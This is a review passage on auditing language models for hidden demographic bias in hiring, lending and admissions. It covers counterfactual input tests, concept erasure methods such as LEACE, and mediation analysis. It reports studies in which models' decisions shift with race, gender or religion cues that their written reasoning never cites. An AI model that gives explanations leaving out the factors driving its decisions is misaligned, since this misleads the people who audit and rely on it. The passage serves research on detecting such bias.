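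Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated most of the process. They were looking for factors that change a model's decision but that the model does not cite in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Their pipeline works as follows:

1. Software sorts the applications into 10 groups of similar texts and picks three from each group.
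2. A language model reads these 30 applications, without seeing any decisions, and suggests factors that might matter.
3. For each factor, it writes instructions for adding the factor to an application or removing it. Another model creates the two versions, and a judge model rejects factors whose versions differ in other ways.
4. The model under audit decides on both versions. If it cites the factor in more than 30% of the pairs where its decision changed, the pipeline drops the factor.
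5. A statistical test checks whether the changed decisions favour one version, as in the Howard example, with a stricter threshold because there are many factors. The pipeline tests the surviving factors on more and more applications and abandons those that are unlikely to reach significance.

Arcuschin and colleagues ran this kind of test on seven models for hiring, loans and university admissions. In one loan application, adding a sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The model never cited religion in its reasoning, but it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a serious problem in one version and as acceptable in the other. Over 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often.

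The pipeline found unmentioned gender effects on hiring in five of the seven models, and effects of Black-sounding names or other racial cues in five. Across the three tasks and six of the models, all 22 gender effects favoured women and all 21 race or ethnicity effects favoured the minority group. In hiring, the effects were mostly 3 to 5 points. These results agree with what Karvonen and Marks found by hand on the same résumés, though their effects were larger. The pipeline also found factors that nobody had specified, including a preference for Spanish speakers in one model and for formally written loan applications in two.

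The counts of 22 and 21 make the evidence look stronger than it is, because the pipeline often tested the same bias in several ways. For example, it counted changing "he" to "she" separately from changing "Neil" to "Neila". About a third of the effects it flagged have 95% confidence intervals that include zero. But if these were mostly false alarms, we would expect some to favour men or the majority group, and none did.

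Arcuschin and colleagues also tested whether the pipeline could find biases they had planted. They instructed a model to favour or disfavour some factor, and either to hide this or to state it in its reasoning. The pipeline caught 34 of the 40 hidden biases and correctly filtered out all 40 stated ones. This is a good test of whether the pipeline can confirm a bias once someone has proposed the right factor, but a weaker test of whether it would propose that factor itself.

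### How much should a field matter?

A changed decision does not show that the model made a mistake. If a hospital's model gives a patient higher priority after someone changes the neighbourhood in the patient's record, the model may be responding to real information about health risks. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, therefore ask how much weight a field should have, given what it predicts.

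Wu and Xiao simulated patients with twelve numerical fields. Eight fields always helped predict the patient's risk. The other four were proxies, whose values depended partly on which of two hidden groups the patient belonged to. They controlled whether the proxies also helped predict risk. In the main test, they showed a language model 80 example patients with risk scores, then asked it which of two new patients to prioritise. The prompt never mentioned the groups.

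To measure reliance on the proxies, they took one patient in each pair, the target, and gave the target the proxy values that the same patient would have had in each group. They left everything else unchanged and presented the two patients in both orders. The proxy-specific effect is the resulting change in how often the model chose the target:

PSE = 100 × average over all pairs of (P₁ − P₀)

P₁ is the fraction of the two orders in which the model chooses the target when the target has group 1's proxy values, and P₀ is the same fraction when it has group 0's. If the model chooses the target in both orders with group 1's values but in only one order with group 0's, the pair contributes 100 × (1 − 0.5) = 50 points. A pair in which the proxies make no difference contributes 0.

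Wu and Xiao then calculated the same effect for a reference learner, a Bayesian linear regression fitted to the same 80 examples. Its prior is that the weight on each field is probably close to zero, and its estimates move away from zero only as far as the examples support. Comparing the model with the learner gives one of three verdicts. If the 95% confidence interval for the difference is entirely above zero, the model's reliance is excessive. If it is entirely below zero, the reliance is insufficient. If the interval includes zero, the audit has found no departure from what the evidence warrants. An audit with few pairs will reach this last verdict too easily because its intervals will be wide.

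In the first test, the proxies predicted nothing. The learner's effect averaged zero, but the four language models had effects of 21 to 29 points. Wu and Xiao also divided each proxy's values into four categories and displayed them either as "level 1" to "level 4" or as arbitrary two-letter codes. The table includes these results.

| Model | Numbers | Ordered levels | Arbitrary codes |
|---|---|---|---|
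| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21 | 8.6 | −1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24 | 10.1 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3.7-max | 25 | 26.8 | 10.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29 | 7.3 | 2.0 |

The levels and the codes carry the same information, but every model relied more on the levels, although for DeepSeek the difference could be due to chance. The models apparently tend to treat a higher level as a sign of greater need. Since the levels also differ between the groups, this tendency favours one group even if the model has inferred nothing about group membership. An input-output test detects this problem, which a probe for the protected attribute could miss. An auditor can easily check for it by replacing levels such as income bands with codes and seeing whether the decisions change.

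Wu and Xiao next made the proxies more and more predictive, until the learner's effect reached 23 points. They fitted a line to see whether the language models kept up:

model's effect = constant + slope × learner's effect

A slope of 1 would mean that the model adjusted as much as the learner. The pooled slope for Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen was 0.05, so for every 10 points the evidence added, these models added about half a point. GPT-5.6 Terra had a slope of 0.28 when Wu and Xiao measured it twice at each level and averaged the results. DeepSeek's effect was 24 points when the learner's was zero, which is almost all excess, and 21 points when the learner's was 23, which is about right. An ordinary audit would give nearly the same result in both cases.

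The learner has an advantage, because Wu and Xiao built it for data with a linear pattern and set it up with the noise level of the scores. Some of the failure to adjust may therefore reflect how hard it is to extract a rule from 80 rows of numbers in a prompt. The reliance on useless proxies is still a fault, because it should be zero under the true rule as well.

They also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on real hospital records, asking which of two discharged patients to call first. The proxies were the patient's insurer and the source of admission, neither of which affected the risk rule. Replacing them with values drawn from the other racial group's pattern changed the choice by only 0.2 points on average, compared with 1.3 points for the learner. However, in most of the 1,200 pairs, the replacement happened to leave both categories unchanged. Among the 379 pairs where at least one changed,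 the effect was still only 0.5 points.

Claude does not always ignore insurance. When Wu and Xiao changed every target's insurer from Blue Cross/Blue Shield to Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes, and made Medicaid predict higher risk, Claude's choice shifted by 40.3 points. The true rule warranted a shift of 10.4. They caution that this test differs from the first in several ways, so it does not explain why the first effect was so small. It does show that a near-zero average effect does not guarantee that a model will treat a particular change sensibly.

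Applying this audit to hiring would require data on what predicts good work, but employers usually know only how the people they hired performed. The audit's result is also purely statistical, and Wu and Xiao leave open whether a use is lawful or fair. If a zip code predicts loan repayment partly because it reveals race, a model could give it exactly the weight the evidence supports and still use it as a proxy in Prince and Schwarcz's sense.

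### What a changed cue leaves open

Each of these tests covers only the cues that a person or program selected to change. Arcuschin and colleagues' pipeline searches more widely, but it can't test a factor that the language model never generates. Defenders of input-output tests can reply that internal audits have a similar weakness, since someone has to choose the texts that define a direction.

It is also difficult to tell whether a cue affected a model's output because the model linked it to race. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) hints that models connect dialect with race. Asked to name the speakers of sentences in African American English, Claude Haiku chose names such as Jamal and Deshawn. But the prompt called for a guess, and the model may not make the same inference when assessing an applicant. The two models that favoured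 formally written loan applications could also mark the dialect down only because it sounds informal.

Carefully designed tests can separate some of these explanations. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) turned each of 2,484 résumés into male and female versions that differed in name, title, pronouns and descriptions such as "decisive" or "empathetic". All five models, each playing two kinds of recruiter, estimated salaries 1% to 3% higher for the male versions. On 300 of the résumés, the researchers then varied the descriptions separately from the name, title and pronouns. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest.

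An auditor could similarly test the Howard example by comparing several historically Black colleges with other colleges of equal prestige. If the gap persisted, prestige would be a less plausible explanation, but the colleges might still differ in some way the auditor hadn't measured. Young and Matthews also describe a study by Tonneau and colleagues of 14.8 million prompts, in which the size and even the direction of the apparent bias depended on which cue was used for the same group. Arcuschin and colleagues concede that their method can't identify the exact causal path, but they cite Karvonen and Marks's experiments on model internals as evidence that representations of race and gender cause similar biases.

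Supporters of testing only inputs and outputs can answer that we often don't need to know how the model reached its decision. The Howard graduate loses the interview whether the model marks down applicants it infers are Black or underrates the college. Liability may not depend on the cause either, since a disparate impact claim does not require proof that the model inferred anyone's race. This argument is persuasive for deciding whether the applicant was harmed, but less so for repairing the model. If the cause is the college's prestige, telling the model to ignore prestige might help, but if the cause is race, the same instruction could leave the bias in place.

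## Whether erasing an attribute removes only that attribute

An auditor who suspects that race explains a gap between Howard and Georgetown graduates could erase race from the model's activations and rerun the résumés. Even if the gap disappears, the model may not have been using race, because groups that differ in race usually differ in other ways, and erasure can remove those differences too. Erasure can also leave much of the information about race in place.

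### From repeated projection to a single edit

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection, the method behind amnesic probing. It works in rounds:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the attribute from the activations.
2. Remove from each activation x the part that the probe's weights w respond to, so that the probe gives everyone the same score: x′ = x − [(x · w) ÷ (w · w)] w
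3. Train a new probe on the edited activations, and repeat until no linear probe beats always guessing the larger group.

One round of removal is rarely enough, because a new probe can usually find another direction that carries some of the same information. Ravfogel and colleagues tested the method on GloVe, an older system that gives each word a fixed list of numbers. At first, a linear classifier could perfectly separate words associated with men from words associated with women. Its accuracy fell to 54.4% after ten rounds and 49.3% after 35. Removing ten hand-picked directions, such as the difference between "she" and "he", only lowered it to 80.7%.

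However, many rounds of projection do a lot of damage to the other relationships between words. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found that one projection along the difference between the groups' averages hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds did, and did less of this damage.

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that no linear predictor of the attribute beats a constant guess exactly when all groups have the same average activation. A single edit that makes these averages equal can therefore be enough to prevent linear prediction. The proof uses the fact that a linear predictor's average output for a group equals its output at the group's average activation. If the averages are equal, the predictor gives every group the same average output, and any variation around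 that output can only increase its expected loss. If the averages differ, starting from a constant guess and adding a small weight along the direction of the difference reduces the loss.

"Beats" here is measured by convex losses, which researchers normally use to train linear probes, and not by accuracy. Suppose a predictor's outputs are −1 and 1 for one group, and −3, 1, 1 and 1 for the other. Both groups average 0, but a lender who approves everyone above 0 would approve 50% of the first group and 75% of the second.

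Many edits make the averages coincide. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the activations least:

minimise the average of |r(x) − x|², subject to equal group averages of r(x)

The solution is a formula that requires no training of probes:

r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − m)

Here m is the average activation of everyone. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, Q picks out the directions in which the groups' rescaled averages differ, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. With two groups, the formula reduces to

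r(x) = x − t(x)d

where d is the difference between the two averages, and t(x) is the score that a linear regression for predicting the group gives to x, centred on zero and scaled so that the groups' average scores differ by 1. Every activation moves parallel to d, and the activations most typical of either group move furthest.

LEACE removes far fewer directions than the older method, nullspace projection. To erase part-of-speech information from BERT's activations, Belrose and colleagues had to remove 360 directions with 20 rounds of the older method, but only 17 directions with LEACE.

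### Erasing race from a model that ignores it

Even the smallest edit that erases an attribute can mislead an auditor. For example, a lender's model might have activations made up of two numbers, one for race and one for credit history. White applicants average (1, 0.5) and Black applicants average (−1, −0.5), and within each group the activations spread equally in all directions. The model's score is the second number, so the model doesn't use the race number. The average score is 0.5 for White applicants and −0.5 for Black applicants, a gap of 1.

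The averages differ by (2, 1). Because the spread is equal in all directions, LEACE and the single projection make the same edit here, removing each activation's component along (2, 1).

| Applicant | Before | After | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average White applicant | (1, 0.5) | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average Black applicant | (−1, −0.5) | (0, 0) | −0.5 | 0 |
| Applicant midway on race, strong credit history | (0, 1) | (−0.4, 0.8) | 1 | 0.8 |
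| Black applicant with the White average for credit history | (−1, 0.5) | (−0.4, 0.8) | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The edit reduces the gap from 1 to 0 by removing part of the credit history, but the auditor concludes that the model was using race.

Comparing a matched pair gives the right answer. A White and a Black applicant who both have a credit history of 0.5 have activations (1, 0.5) and (−1, 0.5). The original model gives both a score of 0.5, so race makes no difference. The auditor could also use such pairs to choose what to erase. Their activations differ by (2, 0), and erasing that direction leaves every score unchanged. The gap stays at 1, which correctly indicates that it came from credit history. Neither test can show whether credit history is itself a proxy for race.

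The original model ignored race, but the edited model scores the matched pair differently, giving the White applicant 0 and the Black applicant 0.8. Its score is now 0.8 times the credit history minus 0.4 times the race number, so erasing race made the model depend on it.

If a score is a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, with weights w, LEACE changes an applicant's score by −t(x) times w · d, where w · d is the original gap between the groups' average scores. Erasure therefore always closes the gap, whatever the model was using. At a language model's last layer, the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No" is roughly such a weighted sum, so closing the gap there is no evidence that the model used race. Erasure at an earlier layer has less predictable effects because the later layers are not linear, but it still removes whatever else differs between the groups' average activations.

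### Probes that pick up the task

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proved that a probe often will not find a purer direction for race than the difference between the averages, even in conditions that strongly favour the probe. The proof assumes that one set of numbers in the activation represents the attribute and a separate set represents the task, and that the first set predicts the attribute perfectly, so the probe can predict the attribute without the task numbers. But classifiers are commonly trained to maximise the margin, the distance between the boundary and the cases nearest to it. If the task numbers happen to push those few cases further from the boundary, the probe will give the task numbers some weight.

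The first projection then mixes the two sets of numbers, and later rounds cannot separate them. As the rounds continue, the activations shrink, and the method can eventually destroy all the information in them.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on classifiers that they had taught not to use the attribute, by training each one only on examples with a single value of it. Erasing the attribute should not have affected these classifiers. One task was to judge whether a sentence contradicts another, and the attribute was the presence of negation words such as "never". Nullspace projection eventually reduced the classifier to guessing whenever the attribute and the answer were related. In two tasks with tweets, where the attributes were the author's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60% under the same conditions.

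Stopping the erasure early does not solve the problem. In an artificial task, the classifier had to detect number words, and the attribute was the length of the text. When length matched the answer in 80% of the examples, the classifier's accuracy began to drop after a few rounds of erasure. By then, changing the length of a text changed the classifier's probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the erasure. As in the lending example, the erasure had created a dependence that was not there before. An auditor would have been wrong to conclude from the drop in accuracy that the classifier had been using length.

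A cruder method of erasure can also exaggerate an effect, as it did in the amnesic probing experiments. When Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech at every layer of LLaMA-7B, its text-prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, but to 3.24 with an older method that, like LEACE, equalises the averages. Erasing random directions left the loss at 0.69.

### When the attribute survives

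Erasure can also fail by leaving the attribute readable. One of the earliest warnings concerned adversarial training, in which a model learns its task while a second network, the adversary, tries to predict the attribute from the model's activations. Training rewards the model when the adversary fails.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, applied adversarial training to a model that predicted the sentiment of tweets, using African American English and Standard American English as stand-ins for the author's race. At the end of training, the adversary predicted the dialect correctly 49% of the time, no better than chance. They then trained a new network with the same design on the same activations, and it was right 56% of the time, or 59.7% on tweets the model had not seen. For a model that predicted whether a tweet mentioned another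 user, the new network reached 63.1%. Without adversarial training, accuracy on the two tasks had been 64.5% and 71.5%, so the method removed some of the information but much less than the adversary's failure suggested. A likely reason is that the model only had to defeat one particular adversary.

Linear erasure has a more precise guarantee, but it covers only linear predictors. In the GloVe experiment, where the linear classifier had fallen to 49.3%, a small neural network could still identify a word's gender association 85% of the time. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, found the same with current image networks. They applied LEACE to 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, treating one attribute in each pair as the task and erasing the other. On new photographs, linear probes recovered the erased attribute with an average AUROC of 0.54 to 0.55, depending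 on the image network, while small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90.

LEACE guarantees that a fully trained linear probe will have an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE. An auditor can easily miss that this check therefore provides no information about new data or nonlinear predictors.

Language models contain many nonlinear layers, so later layers may be able to recover race after an auditor has erased it linearly from an earlier one. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) showed that even a linear final layer can sometimes recover it, depending partly on how many answers the model chooses between.

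When a model can give only two answers, the risk is limited, because its decision can itself serve as a guess about race. If a model approves 60% of one group and 50% of another equally large group, someone guessing race from its decisions would be right 55% of the time. So if no linear classifier can guess race correctly more than 51% of the time, a linear decision's approval rates for the two groups can't differ by more than two percentage points.

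This protection can fail when a model has more than two possible answers. In the earlier example, where no linear probe could fully sort the activations by race, Black applicants had activations of (1, 1) or (−1, −1) and White applicants had (1, −1) or (−1, 1). A linear model with four possible answers can give a different answer for each of these activations, so the answer reveals the applicant's race. In experiments with BERT's representations of biographies, gender was erased and classifiers were then deliberately trained to leak it. Classifiers with four to eight possible answers recovered gender almost perfectly.

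Classifiers trained for an ordinary purpose may leak much less. For pairs of professions, classifiers trained only to predict the profession revealed less about gender than those trained to leak it. An employer who asks a model for "Yes" or "No" is closer to the case where erasure protects the attribute than one who asks it to sort applicants into ten grades.

### Erasing race while keeping credit history

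One possible remedy in the lending example is to erase only the part of race that credit history does not explain. Ravfogel and colleagues had noticed in *Null It Out* that gender could still be readable among the nurses alone when it was unreadable across a whole set of biographies, so they trained each probe on people from a single profession.

LEACE has the same limitation, because it equalises the groups' averages over everyone. Belrose and colleagues used it to erase gender from BERT's representations of biographies, then measured the gap between the shares of women and men whose profession a classifier identified correctly. The gap, averaged over professions, fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they retrained the classifier on the edited representations, the gap rose to 0.158. The retrained classifier apparently used other information that helped predict profession and worked better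 for one gender.

He and colleagues prove that if the attribute is associated with the task, any edit that equalises the groups' overall averages and keeps at least some linear information about the task must leave the attribute linearly readable among people with the same task label.

The main example involves chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The hospital wants to share activations that help others detect a collapsed lung, without revealing which patients had a chest tube, a common treatment for it. About 88% of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. Suppose a score averages 1 for collapsed lungs and 0 for the others, regardless of tubes. Patients with tubes then average 0.88 and the rest average 0.11. To equalise these averages while keeping the same separation between patients with and without a collapsed lung, the edit must lower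 the scores of patients with tubes by 0.77 relative to patients with the same diagnosis and no tube. The edit therefore introduces a difference between patients with the same diagnosis, based on whether they have a tube, that was absent from the original score.

He and colleagues propose a version of LEACE that equalises the averages separately among patients with and without a collapsed lung. The table gives the AUROC for each method on activations from a network trained on chest X-rays.

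| What a classifier tries to detect | No erasure | LEACE | Version that holds diagnosis fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung (linear classifier) | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung (small neural network) | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, among all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |

The new version keeps most of the linear information about the diagnosis and, among patients with the same diagnosis, hides the tube about as well as LEACE does. But the tube remains easier to guess overall, because the diagnosis is a strong clue. An auditor who looked only at the last row would wrongly conclude that the new version leaks more information about the tube. The new version also requires labels for both the diagnosis and the tube. Only about 100 of the images used to fit it showed a tube without a collapsed lung,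 which made that part of the estimate unreliable. In the photographs of faces, the improvement appeared mainly where the two attributes were strongly associated, and over all pairs it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

For the lender's model, this version would remove only the race number and leave the gap at 1. It uses statistics to hold other factors fixed, as the matched pairs do by design. The auditor still has to choose those factors in advance, and any left out can confound the result.

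*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLICE, which equalises the overall averages, as LEACE does, but also preserves the covariance between the activations and a chosen task label. The paper tests both methods on sentences about professions, some of which are male or female by definition, such as "waitress", and others only by stereotype, such as "plumber". Before erasure, a one-unit increase in a profession's male stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" in Llama 3 8B by 3.98. After either method, the multiplier was below 1. The multiplier for factual gender fell from 19.02 to 7.68 with LEACE, but only to 13.43 with SPLICE.

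SPLICE therefore keeps more of the information a developer wants, but it can distort the activations more, and it sometimes fails in a model's middle layers. In Llama 2 7B, it overshot and raised the factual multiplier from 15.71 to 24.27. Holstege and colleagues also prove that an ordinary linear classifier, if retrained on the edited activations without a penalty on large weights, makes the same predictions after SPLICE as after LEACE, so SPLICE loses its advantage. SPLICE doesn't fix the inference about the lender either, because it still moves both groups to the same average, and the gap closes even though the model never read race.

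### The price of perfect erasure

Removing every trace of an attribute, nonlinear traces included, necessarily removes other information. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an upper limit on how much can remain:

I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A)

X is the original activation, Z the erased one and A the attribute. The left side measures how much Z reveals about X, and the right side measures how uncertain we remain about X once we know A. Suppose there are four equally likely activations, two for each race. Identifying one of the four takes two bits of information, and race accounts for one of them, so Z can keep at most one bit. An eraser can reach this limit by pairing each activation from one group with a different one from the other and mapping both to the same value.

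The limit does not specify which bit survives. If each group has one activation for good credit history and one for bad, an eraser could merge the first group's good activation with the second group's bad one. By this measure, it would retain as much information as an eraser that matched good with good, but a lender could no longer use the result to assess credit. The proofs also assume finitely many possible activations, with none shared between groups, and the limit is reachable only if the groups' distributions have the same shape. On an OpenAI model's embeddings of online comments, the resulting method hid religion better than earlier nonlinear methods while losing a similar amount of other information, but it had to estimate the distributions from samples, so the guarantee was no longer exact.

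Two papers try to make nonlinear erasure more practical. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) minimises the statistical dependence between the activations and the attribute, and tracks how much useful information is lost in the process. Less is lost in more capable language models, whose activations better separate the attribute from other information. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) notes that earlier nonlinear methods could not guarantee that they had removed an attribute rather than just made it harder to find. It trains an autoencoder, a network that learns to encode and reconstruct activations, and proves that this removes the attribute under certain conditions. These conditions apply to the whole population, but an auditor has only a sample.

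Belrose and colleagues suspect that no general method can hide an attribute from every nonlinear predictor without destroying other information, unless we know in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, a network could encode the attribute like an encrypted message, and removing it would be at least as hard as decoding it. More thorough erasure would not fix the auditor's inference, because if activations contain no information about race, any score computed from them has the same distribution in both groups, and the lender's gap would close again.

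### What an auditor can conclude

If erasure changes a model's decisions, the auditor can conclude that the decisions depended on something that differed between the groups in the texts used to fit the eraser, which might be race, credit history, formality or a mixture. To attribute the change to race, the auditor needs a direction that isolates race from the other candidates, such as one computed from matched pairs, and evidence that the edit left the other candidates intact.

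If the decisions stay the same, the auditor can conclude only that they did not depend on what the eraser removed. The model could still be using nonlinear information about race, or even using race linearly. Suppose the lender's model scored applicants by their credit history minus half of the race number. Both groups would average 0, and removing the component along (2, 1) would not change anyone's score, so erasure would miss this use of race. The matched pair would reveal it, because a White and a Black applicant with the same credit history of 0.5 would receive scores of 0 and 1, respectively.

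Kumar and colleagues recommend testing the eraser on a model known not to use the attribute. An auditor could train a small classifier to make the same decision from the same activations, using applicants of only one race so that relying on race would not improve its accuracy in training. The auditor would then erase race from the classifier's inputs. If the classifier's decisions change about as much as those of the model under audit, the change in the audited model's decisions is not evidence that it used race.

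## Whether an intervention shows what a model does or only what it could do

Suppose an auditor has a direction that represents only race, and pushing a résumé's activation along it changes the hiring model's answer. This is evidence of potential dependence, because some change to the model's representation of race would alter the decision. An applicant is more likely to care about actual dependence. For the Howard line to lose someone an interview because of race, it must shift the model's representation of race enough to change the answer.

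### The part of an effect that passes through race

Mediation analysis measures actual dependence by splitting the effect of a cue into parts. Let x be a résumé that mentions Georgetown, and x′ the same résumé with Howard instead. M(x) is the model's representation of race when it processes x. Y(x, m) is the probability of "Yes" when the model processes x but the auditor sets the representation of race to m.

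total effect = Y(x′, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x))

indirect effect = Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x))

direct effect = Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x))

An ordinary swap of the two colleges gives the total effect. To measure the indirect effect, the auditor runs the Howard résumé, saves the representation of race, and inserts it while the model processes the Georgetown résumé. The model still receives the word "Georgetown", and only the representation of race comes from the other résumé. Researchers call this kind of copying activation patching. If race varies along a direction u of length 1, the patch is

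h′ = h + (h* · u − h · u)u

where h is the Georgetown activation and h* the Howard one. In the toy model where the first number represents race, patching from (2.8, 4) into (1.2, 5) gives (2.8, 5).

Here are invented probabilities of "Yes" for the four combinations.

| College on the résumé | Race representation from the Georgetown résumé | Race representation from the Howard résumé |
|---|---|---|
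| Georgetown | 50% | 53% |
| Howard | 51% | 58% |

The total effect is 8 points, the indirect effect is 3 and the direct effect is 1. The parts add up to only 4 because the college and the representation of race interact. Changing the representation adds 3 points when the résumé mentions Georgetown but 7 when it mentions Howard. An auditor who starts from the Georgetown résumé would attribute three-eighths of the gap to race, while one who starts from the Howard résumé and removes its racial representation would attribute seven-eighths. Both figures are correct, so an audit should report both.

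The effects of the parts can also cancel. If the representation of race adds 3 points and the representation of prestige subtracts 3, swapping the colleges doesn't change the score, even though the decision actually depends on race.

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann et al., 2020) applied this method to gender bias in language models. In its main example, the model continues "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1% of the time and "she" 22.4% of the time, a ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raises the ratio to 13.1. The paper defines the total effect as the proportional change in the ratio, which is about 92.6.

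They then copied neurons, the individual numbers in an activation, from the "man" sentence into the "nurse" sentence, and did the same for many other professions. In the small version of GPT-2, the effects of copying the neurons one at a time added up to 4.0, but copying them all at once had an effect of 112.3. An auditor who tested each neuron separately would have missed almost all of the effect. For attention heads, which move information between tokens, the sum of the separate effects differed from the joint effect by only 0.7% to 11.3%.

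The copied values came from real sentences, so the effects don't depend on unnaturally large changes. But replacing "nurse" with "man" removes the profession as well as stating a gender, and removing the profession may cause some of the effect.

### Neutralising race in the college test

Karvonen and Marks came closest to running a mediation test for the Howard line. They tested four open models on about 110 résumés, swapping the college between Howard or Morehouse and Georgetown or Emory. The prompt described the culture at Meta, the company supposedly hiring, and included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

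To compute the race directions from their synthetic scenarios, Karvonen and Marks took the usual difference between group averages at each layer, divided each number by its standard deviation, and scaled the result to length 1. They computed gender directions in the same way. They then used affine concept editing, which moves an activation v to a neutral point along each direction:

v′ = v − Σ (v · u − b)u

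Here u is a direction, b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along it, and the sum covers race and gender. The edit was applied at every token in every layer. A simpler edit that set the position to zero left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers, presumably because zero was far from their ordinary activations.

The table averages the results over the four instructions. The gap is the interview rate for the historically Black colleges minus the rate for the other two, in percentage points. MMLU, a test of general knowledge, measures how much the edit damaged the model.

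| Model | Gap before | Gap after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.3 | 0.3 | 82% | 81% | −0.48 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 2.6 | 1.0 | 84% | 88% | −1.11 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 7.6 | −2.1 | 54% | 69% | −3.71 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 7.6 | −1.0 | 58% | 51% | −0.10 |

The edit gives both résumés the same position along the race direction, so the remaining gap is the effect of the college with race held at the midpoint. This is related to the indirect effect but not identical. In the invented example, if the probabilities change in proportion to the representation, the midpoint gives the Georgetown résumé 51.5% and the Howard résumé 54.5%. The gap falls from 8 points to 3, a drop of 5, which is between the 3 and 7 that patching gave.

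Karvonen and Marks concede that they can't definitively isolate race from the other things a college signals, such as prestige, so the models may have favoured Howard for another reason. They consider the edit their strongest evidence that race played a part, because the directions it used came from unrelated scenarios. If the models had responded only to what they had learned about Howard's computing courses, an edit based on racial differences in those scenarios should have left the gap in place.

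This makes race a more plausible explanation, but the edit could have removed other information too. The names that signal race in the scenarios may also signal social class, so the race direction may include some of the status that a college conveys. The edit also neutralised gender, and the line naming Morehouse, a men's college, conveys the applicant's sex. Karvonen and Marks also report no comparison with random directions of the same size.

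Mistral provides better evidence for the racial explanation than Gemma-3 12B does. It began with an equally large gap and lost almost none of its general knowledge after the edit, although its interview rate fell by 7 points. In Gemma-3 12B, the edit raised the overall interview rate by 15 points and reversed the gap, so it evidently changed much more than the response to the college. The reversal could reflect a preference for Georgetown and Emory that race had previously outweighed, but it could equally be a side effect of the edit.

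The models' own explanations cannot replace such a test. Karvonen and Marks used names to signal race and gender, and asked commercial models to explain their decisions. They searched the explanations for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, but found no mention of race or gender, even where interview rates differed significantly. They also examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the name and pronouns. It accepted one résumé under the name Tamika Williams and rejected it under Todd Baker. Both explanations listed the applicant's military background and the résumé's formatting as concerns, but only the explanation for the rejection presented them as decisive.

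### Learning a race subspace from swaps

A difference between averages might miss part of how a model represents race. Distributed alignment search searches for the part of the activation that reproduces the effect of changing the input. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) used it on Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They gave the models invented university and job applications, each with a name and a few qualifications, such as grades and recommendation letters.

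The search looks for a subspace, a set of directions that together carry the information. It works as follows:

1. Take two applications, a target and a source, with different names and qualifications.
2. Run the target application with the source's name in place of its own, and record the answer.
3. Run both original applications, and replace the part of the target's activation that lies in a candidate subspace with the same part of the source's activation.
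4. Adjust the subspace until the answers in step 3 match those in step 2 as often as possible.

In symbols, the swap in step 3 is

h′ = (part of h outside R) + (part of h* inside R)

where h is the target's activation, h* the source's and R the subspace. On new applications, the swap gave the same answer as changing the name 85% of the time for Gemma's admissions decisions and 84% for its hiring decisions. The corresponding figure for Llama was at most about 74%.

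Nguyen and Tan then tried to reduce bias by giving every applicant the average activation within this subspace. They measured bias by giving the model the same qualifications with names from four racial groups and calculating the standard deviation of the decisions. The score is 0 if all four get the same answer and 50 if two are accepted and two rejected. The table shows the results for Gemma.

| Intervention | Admissions: bias score | Admissions: change in acceptance | Hiring: bias score | Hiring: change in acceptance |
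|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | – | 8.6 | – |
| Average within the race subspace | 5.8 | +5.0 | 5.3 | +2.3 |
| Remove the race subspace | 2.6 | +7.6 | 0 | −64.4 |
| Average the whole activation | 11.9 | −0.8 | 29.3 | −23.8 |
| Remove a random subspace | 0 | −55.4 | 0 | −64.4 |

Averaging within the race subspace cut the bias by 57% for admissions and 38% for hiring. The bias scores of zero in the table are failures, because Gemma rejected everyone in those cases. An auditor who looked only at the bias score would have wrongly concluded that removing a random quarter of the activation made the model perfectly fair.

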